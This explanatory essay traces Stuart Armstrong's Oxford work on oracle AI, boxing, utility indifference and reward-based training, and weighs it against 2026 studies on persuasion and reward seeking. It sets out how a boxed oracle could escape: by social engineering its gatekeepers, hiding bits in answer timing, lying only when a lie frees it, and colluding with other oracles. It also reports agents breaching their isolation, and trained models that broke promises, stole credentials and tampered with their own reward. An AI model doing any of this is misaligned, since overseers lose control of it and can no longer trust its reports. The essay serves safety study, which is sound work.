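# Oracle AI, Reduced Impact and Value Selection: Stuart Armstrong's Oxford Work and Its Path from LessWrong to Print

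## Oxford, LessWrong and the oracle idea before 2012

Oracle AI, reduced impact and value selection are three approaches to making a very capable artificial intelligence less dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, developed them from about 2010 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), partly with colleagues there and partly in public on the internet forum LessWrong. An oracle AI would act on the world only by answering questions. A reduced-impact AI would leave the world much as it would have been without it. Value selection is the process by which an AI's values are chosen, learned or updated after it is built, and Armstrong wanted to stop the AI from steering that process. The designs are thought experiments and mathematical sketches about machines that did not exist when he wrote, so the case for and against them rests mostly on argument.

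### The institute and the forum

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. The money came from James Martin, a writer on computing. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. FHI received a small share of it, which Sandberg (2024) puts at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report. Anders Sandberg was one of FHI's longest-serving researchers and had worked with Bostrom on human enhancement and on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain into software. He wrote the report as an insider's memoir and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

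In its first years FHI had a director and three salaried researchers, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, because that was what grants would pay for. Members talked about the dangers of AI, but it was not yet central to their academic research. That began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic. Then, by Sandberg's account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" in a statement, as Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

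The other important organisation was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, co-founded in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky worked on "Friendly AI", his term for an AI whose goals would be good for humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Early advocates of oracles compared their own plans with this ambitious one.

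LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Oxford's FHI started in November 2006 and that later became the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, a long series of essays from 2006 to 2009 on probability, human error, the philosophy of mind and AI. They became the founding texts of LessWrong when it opened in 2009, and newcomers were often told to read them before posting. The two institutes had other close ties. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom co-wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses the safety and moral status of thinking machines. An FHI researcher who posted on LessWrong was therefore addressing a readership that his employer had helped to create.

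### How Armstrong came to Oxford

On 11 March 2008, before he had a post at FHI, Armstrong announced a paper called "Chaining God" on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines that Yudkowsky had set up. In that message, *Chaining God* (2008), he begged for comments, especially additions to section 7, which listed ways the paper might be wrong.

The paper proposed a chain of AIs, each more advanced than the one before. Humans could not understand the most advanced machine well enough to trust it, but they might understand the first, which would vouch for the second, and so on. LessWrong's *AGI chaining* notes that Armstrong thought the method very conservative, because the chain would learn only from present human values and would probably miss the best possible future. He presented the idea at an Oxford seminar while he was a senior researcher at InhibOx, a computational drug-discovery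 company. In the paper's abstract, Armstrong claimed to reduce the hard problem of friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". Trust is arguably not much easier, since the whole chain fails if one AI wrongly vouches for the next. But throughout his later work, Armstrong kept the paper's aim of getting some safety without first solving the whole of ethics.

It is slightly uncertain when Armstrong joined FHI. Sandberg writes that the institute hired him as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, a year before Daniel Dewey, but also lists a technical report Armstrong wrote for FHI in 2010. Either Armstrong wrote for the institute before he had that job or Sandberg's memoir is off by a year. In both cases he was sharing drafts publicly before he got the job, and his LessWrong posts seem to continue that habit. He became a James Martin Research Fellow, and his profile at The Conversation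 lists "ways of mapping humanity's partially defined values onto an artificial entity" among his interests.

### Superintelligence and its goals

All of this work assumes a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than humans at achieving goals across nearly all domains. This definition leaves open whether the AI is conscious and what its goals are.

Armstrong and his colleagues usually make the AI's goals precise with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number. The AI does not know for certain which world its actions will lead to, so for each action it multiplies every world's number by that world's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected value, or expected utility, and the AI picks the action with the highest sum. An action with an even chance of leading to a world worth 10 or a world worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the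 AI would choose a certain 6 instead.

The standard example of how this can go wrong is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom used in a 2003 paper. Its utility function simply counts paperclips. A weak AI with this function would run a factory well. A superintelligence with the same function could make far more paperclips by taking over other factories, then the ground they stand on, then everything else within reach, including people. It would need no malice or malfunction to do this, because people contain atoms that could be made into paperclips and the function assigns no value to keeping people alive.

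Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he set out formally in 2012, answers the objection that anything so intelligent would see that paperclips are a silly thing to live for. It holds that an artificial agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals are independent of each other. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that came to understand human ethics perfectly would get better at predicting humans, but its utility function would still count paperclips. Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He began by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, first as theoretical constructions such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run, and then as physically possible machines. This argument establishes that such agents are possible but gives little indication of which ones engineers are likely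 to build. Possibility was nearly enough for Armstrong's purposes, because it means that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, so somebody has to put them there or else limit what the machine can do without them.

### Boxes and oracles

The idea of confining such a machine is older than the term "oracle". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered it in 1993 and thought it would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them useful-sounding advice that also set it free. People discussing the idea online came to call it "boxing". Yudkowsky tested it in role-plays where he played the AI and sometimes persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out.

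An oracle is a boxed AI that people consult. Bostrom appears to have come up with the name. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits him with suggesting it first, though the EA Forum's *Oracle AI* qualifies this with "apparently". One early dated use, perhaps the earliest to survive, is in *Re: Passive AI*, a message Bostrom sent to the SL4 mailing list on 11 December 2005. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who had compared someone's proposal to Bostrom's "preferred option" of building an oracle. Wilson wrote as if readers would recognise the idea, so Bostrom must have been talking about it for some time.

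Their exchange raised many of the points in the later debate. Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than anything Yudkowsky had proposed, but still tremendously dangerous, because if you ask it for a plan and carry it out, the machine is reshaping the world through you. He called it hopelessly naive to make an oracle generally available, since some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI to serve his own ends. He allowed that a careful team working in secret might use one to reduce the risk on the way to a Friendly AI.

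Bostrom first rejected the word "preferred", since he had no settled opinion. He explained that an oracle was attractive because its goal seemed easier to write down than the instruction to remake the world according to humanity's extrapolated volition. For example, the goal could be to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and deliver it as a ten-page printout. People could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build a more ambitious AI safely. In response to the worry that foolish people would ask dangerous questions, he argued that someone has to control the first powerful AI whatever its design, and that a person unwise enough to ask an oracle such questions would presumably otherwise build a dangerous AI directly.

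That last point is weaker than it looks, because asking a question is far easier than building a superintelligence, so many more people could do it. Bostrom did say that the right to ask would have to be restricted. He also made the whole scheme conditional on designers finding safe rules to stop the machine from, for instance, converting the universe into computing hardware to answer better, but he did not say what those rules would be.

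In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay of 30 August 2008 in the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals, contrary to what people supposed when they periodically reinvented the oracle. Good answers are a tiny fraction of possible outputs, he reasoned, and to find them the AI has to choose what to investigate, gather information and improve its own code. If its goal of answering questions were carelessly specified, the AI might best satisfy it by filling the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

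As a patch, he then considered forbidding the AI to affect the world except through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any breach. But computation moves electrons, a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, and tiny disturbances grow into large ones in chaotic systems such as the weather. Every available action therefore breaks the rule and scores minus infinity, which leaves the AI with no basis for choosing between them. Armstrong's later work on reduced impact tackled this problem with measures that could distinguish large disturbances from trivial ones.

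Yudkowsky concluded that building an oracle was itself a large Friendly AI problem, so it would not avoid the work it was meant to avoid. He did not claim that an oracle was impossible. In a comment under the essay, evidently his own, he added that Bostrom thought the concept might be important, so every year or so Yudkowsky reconsidered it and asked himself how much safety it would provide.

By 2011 people outside this circle were using the term. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) released, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that charity evaluator, asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, why a computer that can work out what the world will look like after each possible action should not report the result instead of acting on it, "what some call 'Oracle AI'". Karnofsky saw no reason why this should be infeasible. When Armstrong, Sandberg and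 Bostrom published their paper on oracles in 2012, the idea already had a name, an informal defence and a list of objections, nearly all of it on mailing lists and blogs.

### Utility indifference

By then Armstrong had contributed one technical device of his own, utility indifference, in the 2010 report for FHI, and several of the later designs use it. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it makes no more paperclips once it is switched off. Utility indifference removes that reason by adjusting the utility function until the AI expects the same score whether or not a chosen event happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builders of a paperclip AI will toss a coin at noon and switch the machine off if it lands tails. The AI expects 1,000 paperclips on heads and 200 on tails, an average of 600, so it would gain 400 paperclips by rigging the coin to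 land heads. The builders then add a correction to its utility in every world where the coin lands tails, C = E(U | heads) − E(U | tails), where E(U | heads) is the utility the AI expects given heads. Here C is 800, so the AI expects 1,000 either way and gains nothing by rigging the coin. However, the correction also makes the AI plan as if tails could never happen. Suppose a more cautious plan would yield 950 paperclips on heads and 300 on tails. Without the correction, the AI would choose the cautious plan, by 625 to 600. With the correction, recalculated for each plan, the cautious plan scores 950 and the original 1,000, so the AI chooses the original. This is useful when the builders want the AI to disregard an event, but hazardous when they want it to prepare for one. An AI made indifferent to its own off-switch in this way would also have no reason to keep the switch working.

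## The 2012 paper: limiting what an oracle can do and say

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) brought the idea of an oracle AI to a peer-reviewed journal, *Minds and Machines*. They asked whether any set of precautions could lower the risk from a superintelligence enough to make it acceptable as an oracle, even though it would be unacceptable if it could act freely. They took no position on whether anyone would ever build such a machine. It was enough for them that nobody had shown it to be impossible.

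Armstrong also wrote a shorter companion chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which covers the same precautions and ranks several of them by usefulness. Some precautions, which he called capability control, limit what the oracle can do, know or output. Others detect misbehavior, and the rest try to shape the oracle's goals.

### The machine they had in mind

"Thinking Inside the Box" does not say how the oracle would be built, because Armstrong and his co-authors thought it too hard to predict which approach to AI would succeed. The paper assumes that the oracle's hardware occupies a bounded place, such as a single computer, and that its operators can easily stop it and reset it to an earlier state. It also assumes that most of the oracle's background knowledge sits in a separate store, which the oracle can read but not alter and which the operators can unplug.

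Each assumption makes a precaution possible. An AI can be boxed only if it hasn't spread across the internet, have its memory wiped only if it can be reset, and be kept ignorant of chemistry only if its knowledge of chemistry can be separated from everything else it knows. Today's large language models fit the second assumption well, because an ordinary conversation leaves the model's stored numbers unchanged and the operators can start a new one. They fit the third badly, because a model's knowledge and reasoning share the same billions of numbers.

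Armstrong thought that even an AI of roughly human ability would be formidable in such a box, because it would be software. Its owners could train one copy in a skill and then duplicate it. They could save a copy at its best and reload it whenever performance dropped. They could also link copies with different skills into what he called a super-committee, which would share information far faster than any human committee. He wanted readers to picture the oracle as a group of extremely clever and convincing people who could research every reply before the human on the other side noticed a delay.

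### What to ask it

"Thinking Inside the Box" argues that even telling an oracle to answer accurately is hard. It describes accuracy as "AI-complete", a computer science term for a problem as hard as building a general AI.

An engineer might ask the oracle whether a bridge will stand. "Yes" is false over a long enough period, since every bridge eventually falls. A list of the forces on every bolt would be true but useless. To give an answer the engineer would call accurate, the oracle has to leave out almost everything and get a few important things right, which requires knowing what she cares about, what she already knows and which errors would mislead her. Nobody can write that down as a short rule. Much of this difficulty remains in Bostrom's 2005 goal of giving the most accurate answer within five seconds, because the goal depends on what "accurate" means.

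An accurate oracle is still possible despite this. A superintelligence could presumably understand people well enough to know what the engineer meant. The unsolved problem is getting it to use that understanding to inform her, because if it knows exactly which errors would mislead her, it can also use them to mislead her.

"Thinking Inside the Box" therefore advises people to ask narrow questions, with answers they can check and consequences they can reverse. A request for the prime factors of a large number is about as safe as a question can be, because the oracle has almost no room to say anything else, anyone can multiply the factors together, and little happens if they are wrong. Bostrom's example of a cancer drug is harder. The question is fairly narrow and a clinical trial would test the answer, but a five-year trial will not reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear. "How should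 we end poverty?" meets none of these conditions. The answer would affect most of human life, nobody could check it without trying it, and a society that had reorganised itself on the oracle's advice could not easily go back.

People who followed this advice strictly would give up much of what makes a superintelligent adviser attractive. They would also still face a danger that Armstrong raised in the companion chapter. The oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off, even if each individual answer could be reversed.

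### Sealing the box

Physical isolation is the most obvious form of capability control, and Armstrong imagined several layers of it. The computer would sit at the bottom of a concrete bunker, in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) containing inert gas or a vacuum. High explosives would surround it, and a gatekeeper would be willing to set them off. The oracle would have no robot arms and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts, because a machine that can operate equipment may be able to build more equipment. Armstrong trusted crude barriers more than sophisticated ones, because a superintelligence might find a flaw in an advanced electronic lock but could not get through a wall by intelligence alone.

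Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged this kind of isolation "reasonably easy" and wanted it used in every case, but never as the only precaution. Armstrong added in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that people probably already had a good idea of how to do capability control, so studying it further would bring only minor gains.

That confidence now looks too high. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation from the internet reached another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident did not test the bunker that the 2012 paper recommended, because OpenAI was running its agents on a working company's research infrastructure and not in a sealed room with no cable leading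 out.

But it matters that nobody had. A company that develops AI has constant reasons to connect its machines to something, whether for data, software or realistic tests, and isolation can fail at every connection. One sealed room may well be easy to build, but the 2012 verdict did not address how to get every developer of a dangerous system to use one and keep using it when it slows their work.

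### Talking its way out

Even a perfectly confined oracle would have to communicate with people to be useful. Armstrong considered its most dangerous tool to be social engineering, which means getting past a barrier by manipulating the people who guard it. He did not think honest guards would solve the problem. The oracle could offer wealth to a selfish guard and the end of war, hunger and disease to an altruistic one, and it could exploit rivalries within the institution that held it. It could also provide brilliant technology with a hidden flaw that served its own purposes.

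Armstrong cited as evidence the games in which Yudkowsky role-played a boxed AI. Yudkowsky had designed the rules to reflect a very strong claim, that a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. The gatekeeper had to talk to him for an agreed minimum time and could not turn away from the screen, and Yudkowsky won only if the gatekeeper freely chose to release him. By Armstrong's account, gatekeepers stood to win $10 if they held out, and Yudkowsky got out in three of five attempts. Five games is a small sample, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so others could not study what had worked.

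Much better evidence now exists on the narrower question of whether machines can already persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of up to ten turns with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers used several leading models of 2025 and 2026 and instructed them to persuade mainly by giving information.

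The table shows how far each group of humans moved people relative to the comparison group, and how many points further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
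| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. All the persuaders except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +2.5). In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's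 average.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. An AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Another arm of the second experiment is directly relevant to oracle design. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words every 92 seconds, roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The restricted AI also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation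 in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false. Because the researchers capped length and speed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a gatekeeper. The AIs in the study were not superintelligent, the participants were strangers taking paid surveys, and shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is far less than persuading a trained guard to open a door. A guard would also know that he was talking to a machine, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But the AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, as a guard presumably would. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and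 3.7 at the 75th, though people who disagree also have further to move.

When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate follow-up they could no longer detect any effect on donations. But an oracle would have to persuade its gatekeeper only once, and the donors had already given their money before the effect faded. The study supports Armstrong's worry about free conversation with an oracle, and it gives some support to the remedy of letting the oracle say less.

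### Letting it say less, and know less

In the strictest version of that remedy, the oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which limits how much information it can communicate. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each answer therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and twenty answers carry at most about 31.7 bits. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of twenty answers. That is enough for the oracle to spell out any string of six letters but not every string of seven, and too few for it to transmit a speech or the code for another AI.

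The limit holds only if the operators have counted all the oracle's options. Armstrong considered letting the oracle give a probability to three figures, which would reduce the need for follow-up questions but leave more room for a hidden message. With about a thousand possible values, each answer can carry almost 10 bits, more than six times as much as a choice among three options. If an oracle with three options also controls whether it replies in the first half-minute or the second, it has six options each time, and twenty replies can carry 51.7 bits. Operators could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed moment.

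Even a tight cap on output limits only the messages an oracle can compose, not the effects of its answers. Suppose a government asks whether it should build the first of two reactor designs. The reply carries at most 1.585 bits but may commit the country for fifty years. If the oracle has a preference about those fifty years, it can act on it with one word, because the government supplied the rest of the information when it framed the question. Armstrong warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a restricted oracle could still push human development in directions of its choosing through the content of its answers. Restricted output therefore offers much less protection unless users also follow the advice to ask narrow questions whose consequences can be reversed.

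Armstrong thought restricting output would be very useful. Of the other restrictions on the oracle's knowledge and memory, he ranked resetting highest, then simulated worlds, then limits on input.

Resetting means returning the oracle to the same starting state after every answer, so that it has no memory of what it said before and cannot carry out some kinds of long-term plan. This takes little effort, assuming resets are easy, and it also makes the 31.7-bit message harder to send, since each of twenty fresh copies would have to work out which part of the message was its own. But the operators can accidentally pass information from one copy to the next. If they ask, "Given that the second compound is safer, is ten milligrams enough?", they tell the new copy what an earlier one answered. Resetting also cannot prevent damage that the oracle can do in a single reply.

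The operators can put the oracle in a simulated world, running it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) that itself runs inside another virtual machine. An oracle that breaks out of the first machine is still in the second, and may not be able to tell whether it has reached the real world. Armstrong thought this useful for a highly technical oracle that answers highly technical questions. An oracle that works on abstract mathematics, for example, needs to know very little about the outside world, so the operators have little to fake. One that gives advice on economic policy needs a detailed and consistent picture of human society, and any superintelligence would be better at spotting inconsistencies in a fake than its builders would be at removing them.

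Limiting the oracle's input came last, because people cannot tell how much information they are giving it. Armstrong explained this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. No general method can calculate it. A better reasoner will usually come closer to it by finding patterns that others have missed, and will therefore learn more from the same data. Even a short question in English about a protein reveals something about the askers' language, their level of science and the illnesses they worry about. Operators could disconnect the oracle's store of knowledge on human psychology and still not know how much psychology it had deduced from their questions. Except in certain closed situations, Armstrong expected people to give away a great deal of information without ever finding out.

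### Catching it in a lie

The operators cannot tell from any of these restrictions whether the oracle is telling the truth, so Armstrong suggested checking a random selection of its answers. The operators would ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. They would choose which ones to work out in full only after the oracle had answered, because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests could answer those honestly and lie elsewhere. Armstrong thought that a thousand thorough checks would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, no matter how many questions it had answered.

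He was right that the total hardly matters, but the estimate is rougher than it sounds. If each of an oracle's answers has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, its chance of passing 1,000 checks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A perfect record over 1,000 checks therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. The operators would need about 3,000 checks to reduce the chance of a perfect record to 5%.

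An error rate is the wrong measure if the oracle lies on purpose. If it answers 100,000 questions and lies only on the one where a false answer will get it out of the box, its error rate is far lower than any human expert's. Checking 1,000 answers at random has a 1% chance of catching the lie, and catching it helps only if the operators finish the check before anyone acts on the answer.

Armstrong hoped that the threat of exposure would itself encourage honesty, but a 1% chance of exposure is a weak threat. Even if the oracle would lose everything if exposed, lying has a higher expected value than honesty whenever a successful lie is worth more than 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times what the oracle gets from continued honest service. If the operators checked half of all answers, the lie would have to be worth more than twice as much, which would deter the oracle from lying for small gains. But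 the operators would then be doing half the work they had built the machine to do. The method also applies only to questions that people can solve, and they would most want a superintelligence for the questions they can't.

Operators could also test an oracle by leaving something it would value, such as extra computing resources or the answer it is looking for, in a place where it has orders not to go. Armstrong thought this test important during early development but almost useless later. He compared it to the Garden of Eden, where the apple was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were not cleverer than God. A machine that leaves the bait alone may be obedient, or it may have recognised the bait, and the second explanation becomes more likely as the machine gets smarter. Taking the bait would be informative at any level of intelligence, but a superintelligence probably would not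 take it.

The last check is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate with each other. Honest oracles will agree because there is one true answer, while liars must happen to choose the same lie. If a question has 1,000 plausible false answers and two oracles each pick one at random, they will agree only once in 1,000 times. The check works much less well when output is restricted. If the only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "undetermined", two are false, so two random liars agree half the time. To compare oracles usefully, operators have to let them say more, which gives each oracle more scope for persuasion.

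The calculation also assumes that lying oracles choose their lies independently, which is doubtful for superintelligences. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both head for the main railway station, each expecting the other to think of it, and two oracles could settle on the most obvious useful lie in the same way. Armstrong proposed making the oracles quite different from one another, with different motives that they kept from each other. He thought this was one of the few cases where limiting an oracle's input would help. These conditions would be hard to meet, because developers who use similar methods and data will probably get similar machines, and Armstrong himself had argued that nobody can tell how much an oracle deduces from what it reads. He thought such checks were probably too uncertain to rely on, and he expected more from work on the oracle's motives.

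## The 2012 paper: shaping what an oracle wants

An oracle that wants to get out can keep trying to manipulate the people it talks to for as long as it runs. Armstrong therefore put most of his hope in motivational control, or shaping what the AI wants so that it has no reason to do harm. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* he wrote that complete success would solve the problem, since the result would be a Friendly AI. He thought partial success would still be a useful addition to the box.

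Armstrong called the task "reverse ethics". The designers already know roughly how they want the oracle to behave. It should stay in the box, answer truthfully and not plot against them. They have to work backwards to motives that would produce this behaviour, and make sure the oracle has them. He saw a tension between these two jobs. Designers can teach an AI fairly easily by rewarding it, but it is hard to know what it has learned. They could check that an AI was following a utility function, but would struggle to write a safe one. Rules fall somewhere between these two methods.

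### Rules

Even a simple-sounding rule like "stay in the box" requires a programmer to define what must stay in. Software can leave a computer by copying itself, so Armstrong's definition of the oracle covered the machine, every copy of its code, every slightly altered copy, any other program that behaves the same way, and any collection of smaller programs that together behave the same way. Without that last part, the oracle could obey the rule and still send itself out in pieces.

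A definition this wide causes a different problem, because it also covers a similar AI that a rival laboratory builds independently. An oracle determined to keep every AI that fits the definition in the box would have a reason to act outside the box and interfere with the rival.

The box is easier to define than "staying in" it. The designers have to let the computer's heat warm the air outside, but they can't let the oracle build a laser and fire it through the wall. Energy leaves the box in both cases, so the rule has to distinguish them in some other way.

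Armstrong thought the biggest challenge was to define space and time, because so many other rules depend on them. Suppose an oracle accepts that it may painlessly kill a person who would die within a microsecond anyway, if some good comes of it. This seems reasonable, since the victim loses almost nothing. But if the oracle can redefine its units so that a thousand years counts as a microsecond, the same principle lets it kill anyone alive. A five-second time limit for answering would fail in the same way.

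Even a correct definition can fail when the AI learns more physics. *Thinking Inside the Box* gives the example of an AI that starts with Newton's physics and then discovers relativity. The rule "stop after an hour" has one meaning in Newton's physics, where time is the same everywhere, but under relativity it depends on whose clock you use. While a clock moving at 80% of the speed of light counts one hour, observers at rest count an hour and forty minutes. An oracle in a bunker would not be moving at that speed, but once it learned that universal time does not exist, it might conclude that a rule based on universal time does not restrict it.

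Human beings went through the same change in physics and kept their appointments, because they understood what appointments were for. A program that follows rules literally needs someone to write the translation from the old theory to the new one, and nobody can do that in advance for a theory that only the oracle will discover. The 2012 paper cites one attempt to formalise such changes, by Peter de Blanc, who in 2011 called them "ontological crises". (An AI's ontology is the set of things it takes to exist.)

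Armstrong still thought rules might be the most secure method if someone could define their terms. Once they had defined space and time, designers could add limits on how long the oracle thinks and which resources it uses.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries things, people or programs score the results, and training adjusts the AI to score higher. Nobody has to define the concepts involved. Armstrong suggested that an AI could learn about time from the ticking of a clock and about space from having a body. Its concepts would probably hold up better under a change in physics because they never depended on an exact definition. If it understood a restriction as its trainers intended, it would follow the purpose of the restriction as well as the wording.

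This advantage has turned out to be real. Today's language models can usually work out what a person means by "stay in the box", although no programmer has defined the phrase. They learned such concepts mainly from human writing and were trained by reward afterwards. That removes much of the difficulty of defining them, but an AI can understand an instruction perfectly and still not be motivated to follow it.

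Armstrong's main concern was that trainers cannot tell which concept the AI has learned. If engineers reward an oracle for correct answers about bridges, it may learn to give true answers or answers that the engineers will accept after checking. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the engineers can check everything, but they can lead to different answers when a question cannot be checked. Armstrong thought the danger was greatest when the oracle moved from training to a new role, because its concepts might not mean the same thing there.

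Training by reward can also give the AI a motive to control the source of the reward. Suppose a supervisor presses a button after each good answer. An oracle that has come to value the button presses themselves could get far more of them by taking control of the button, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking it back. Even if it never took the button, it would learn which replies make people more likely to reward it. Armstrong warned that this trains the oracle in social engineering, the skill that made a boxed oracle dangerous.

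AI companies now train their most capable models partly by reward, so researchers can test these warnings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents saying that the automatic grader rewarded honesty, and others on documents saying that it rewarded finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. As training went on, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For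 a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

In another experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a large Anthropic model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulated tests afterwards, the model stole credentials, attacked outside systems to get an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The version they had started from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, but this was weak evidence of how it would behave when graded. These results are close to Armstrong's worry about new roles, but milder than his worst case, because the researchers found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task at hand.

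It is also hard to predict what an AI will learn from a reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to earn rewards by cheating on programming tasks also became deceptive in other ways. This bad behaviour was much less common when the training instructions said that cheating was allowed, and more common when they strictly forbade it.

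Researchers created these conditions on purpose, which limits what the results show about ordinary training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means). It rated their evidence consistent but weak, and considered the main uncertainty to be whether models would act this way in natural conditions. An incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, came closer to natural conditions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes the agents as apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

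Armstrong expected the AI to study people, since people would give the rewards. In most of these recent cases a program did the grading, so the models mostly attacked software. An oracle that depended on its readers' approval would have the same reason to manipulate them.

### Utility functions

Armstrong doubted that anyone could write a complete, safe utility function for an oracle. He thought this problem was not much simpler than the same problem for an AI that acts freely, and that anyone who solved it could probably build a safe AI that acts freely and would not need an oracle. He hoped instead that designers could use parts of the theory as extra precautions.

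One such piece is a steep discount on the future. Suppose an oracle values any result half as much for every minute it has to wait. A result an hour away is then worth 2⁻⁶⁰ of its full value, less than a billionth of a billionth. The oracle would therefore have almost no reason to start a plan to take over the world next year.

But the oracle could still gain power through a chain of short-term goals. Extra memory would help with its current answer. A second computer would help with the next one, and after that it might help to distract the technician who is about to disconnect the computer. After a year, the oracle could have as much power as if it had planned for it, without ever looking more than a few minutes ahead. Discounting also removes a reason for caution, because an oracle that does not value next year will not mind if its answer causes a disaster then. Discounting also works only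 if the oracle cannot redefine a year as a minute.

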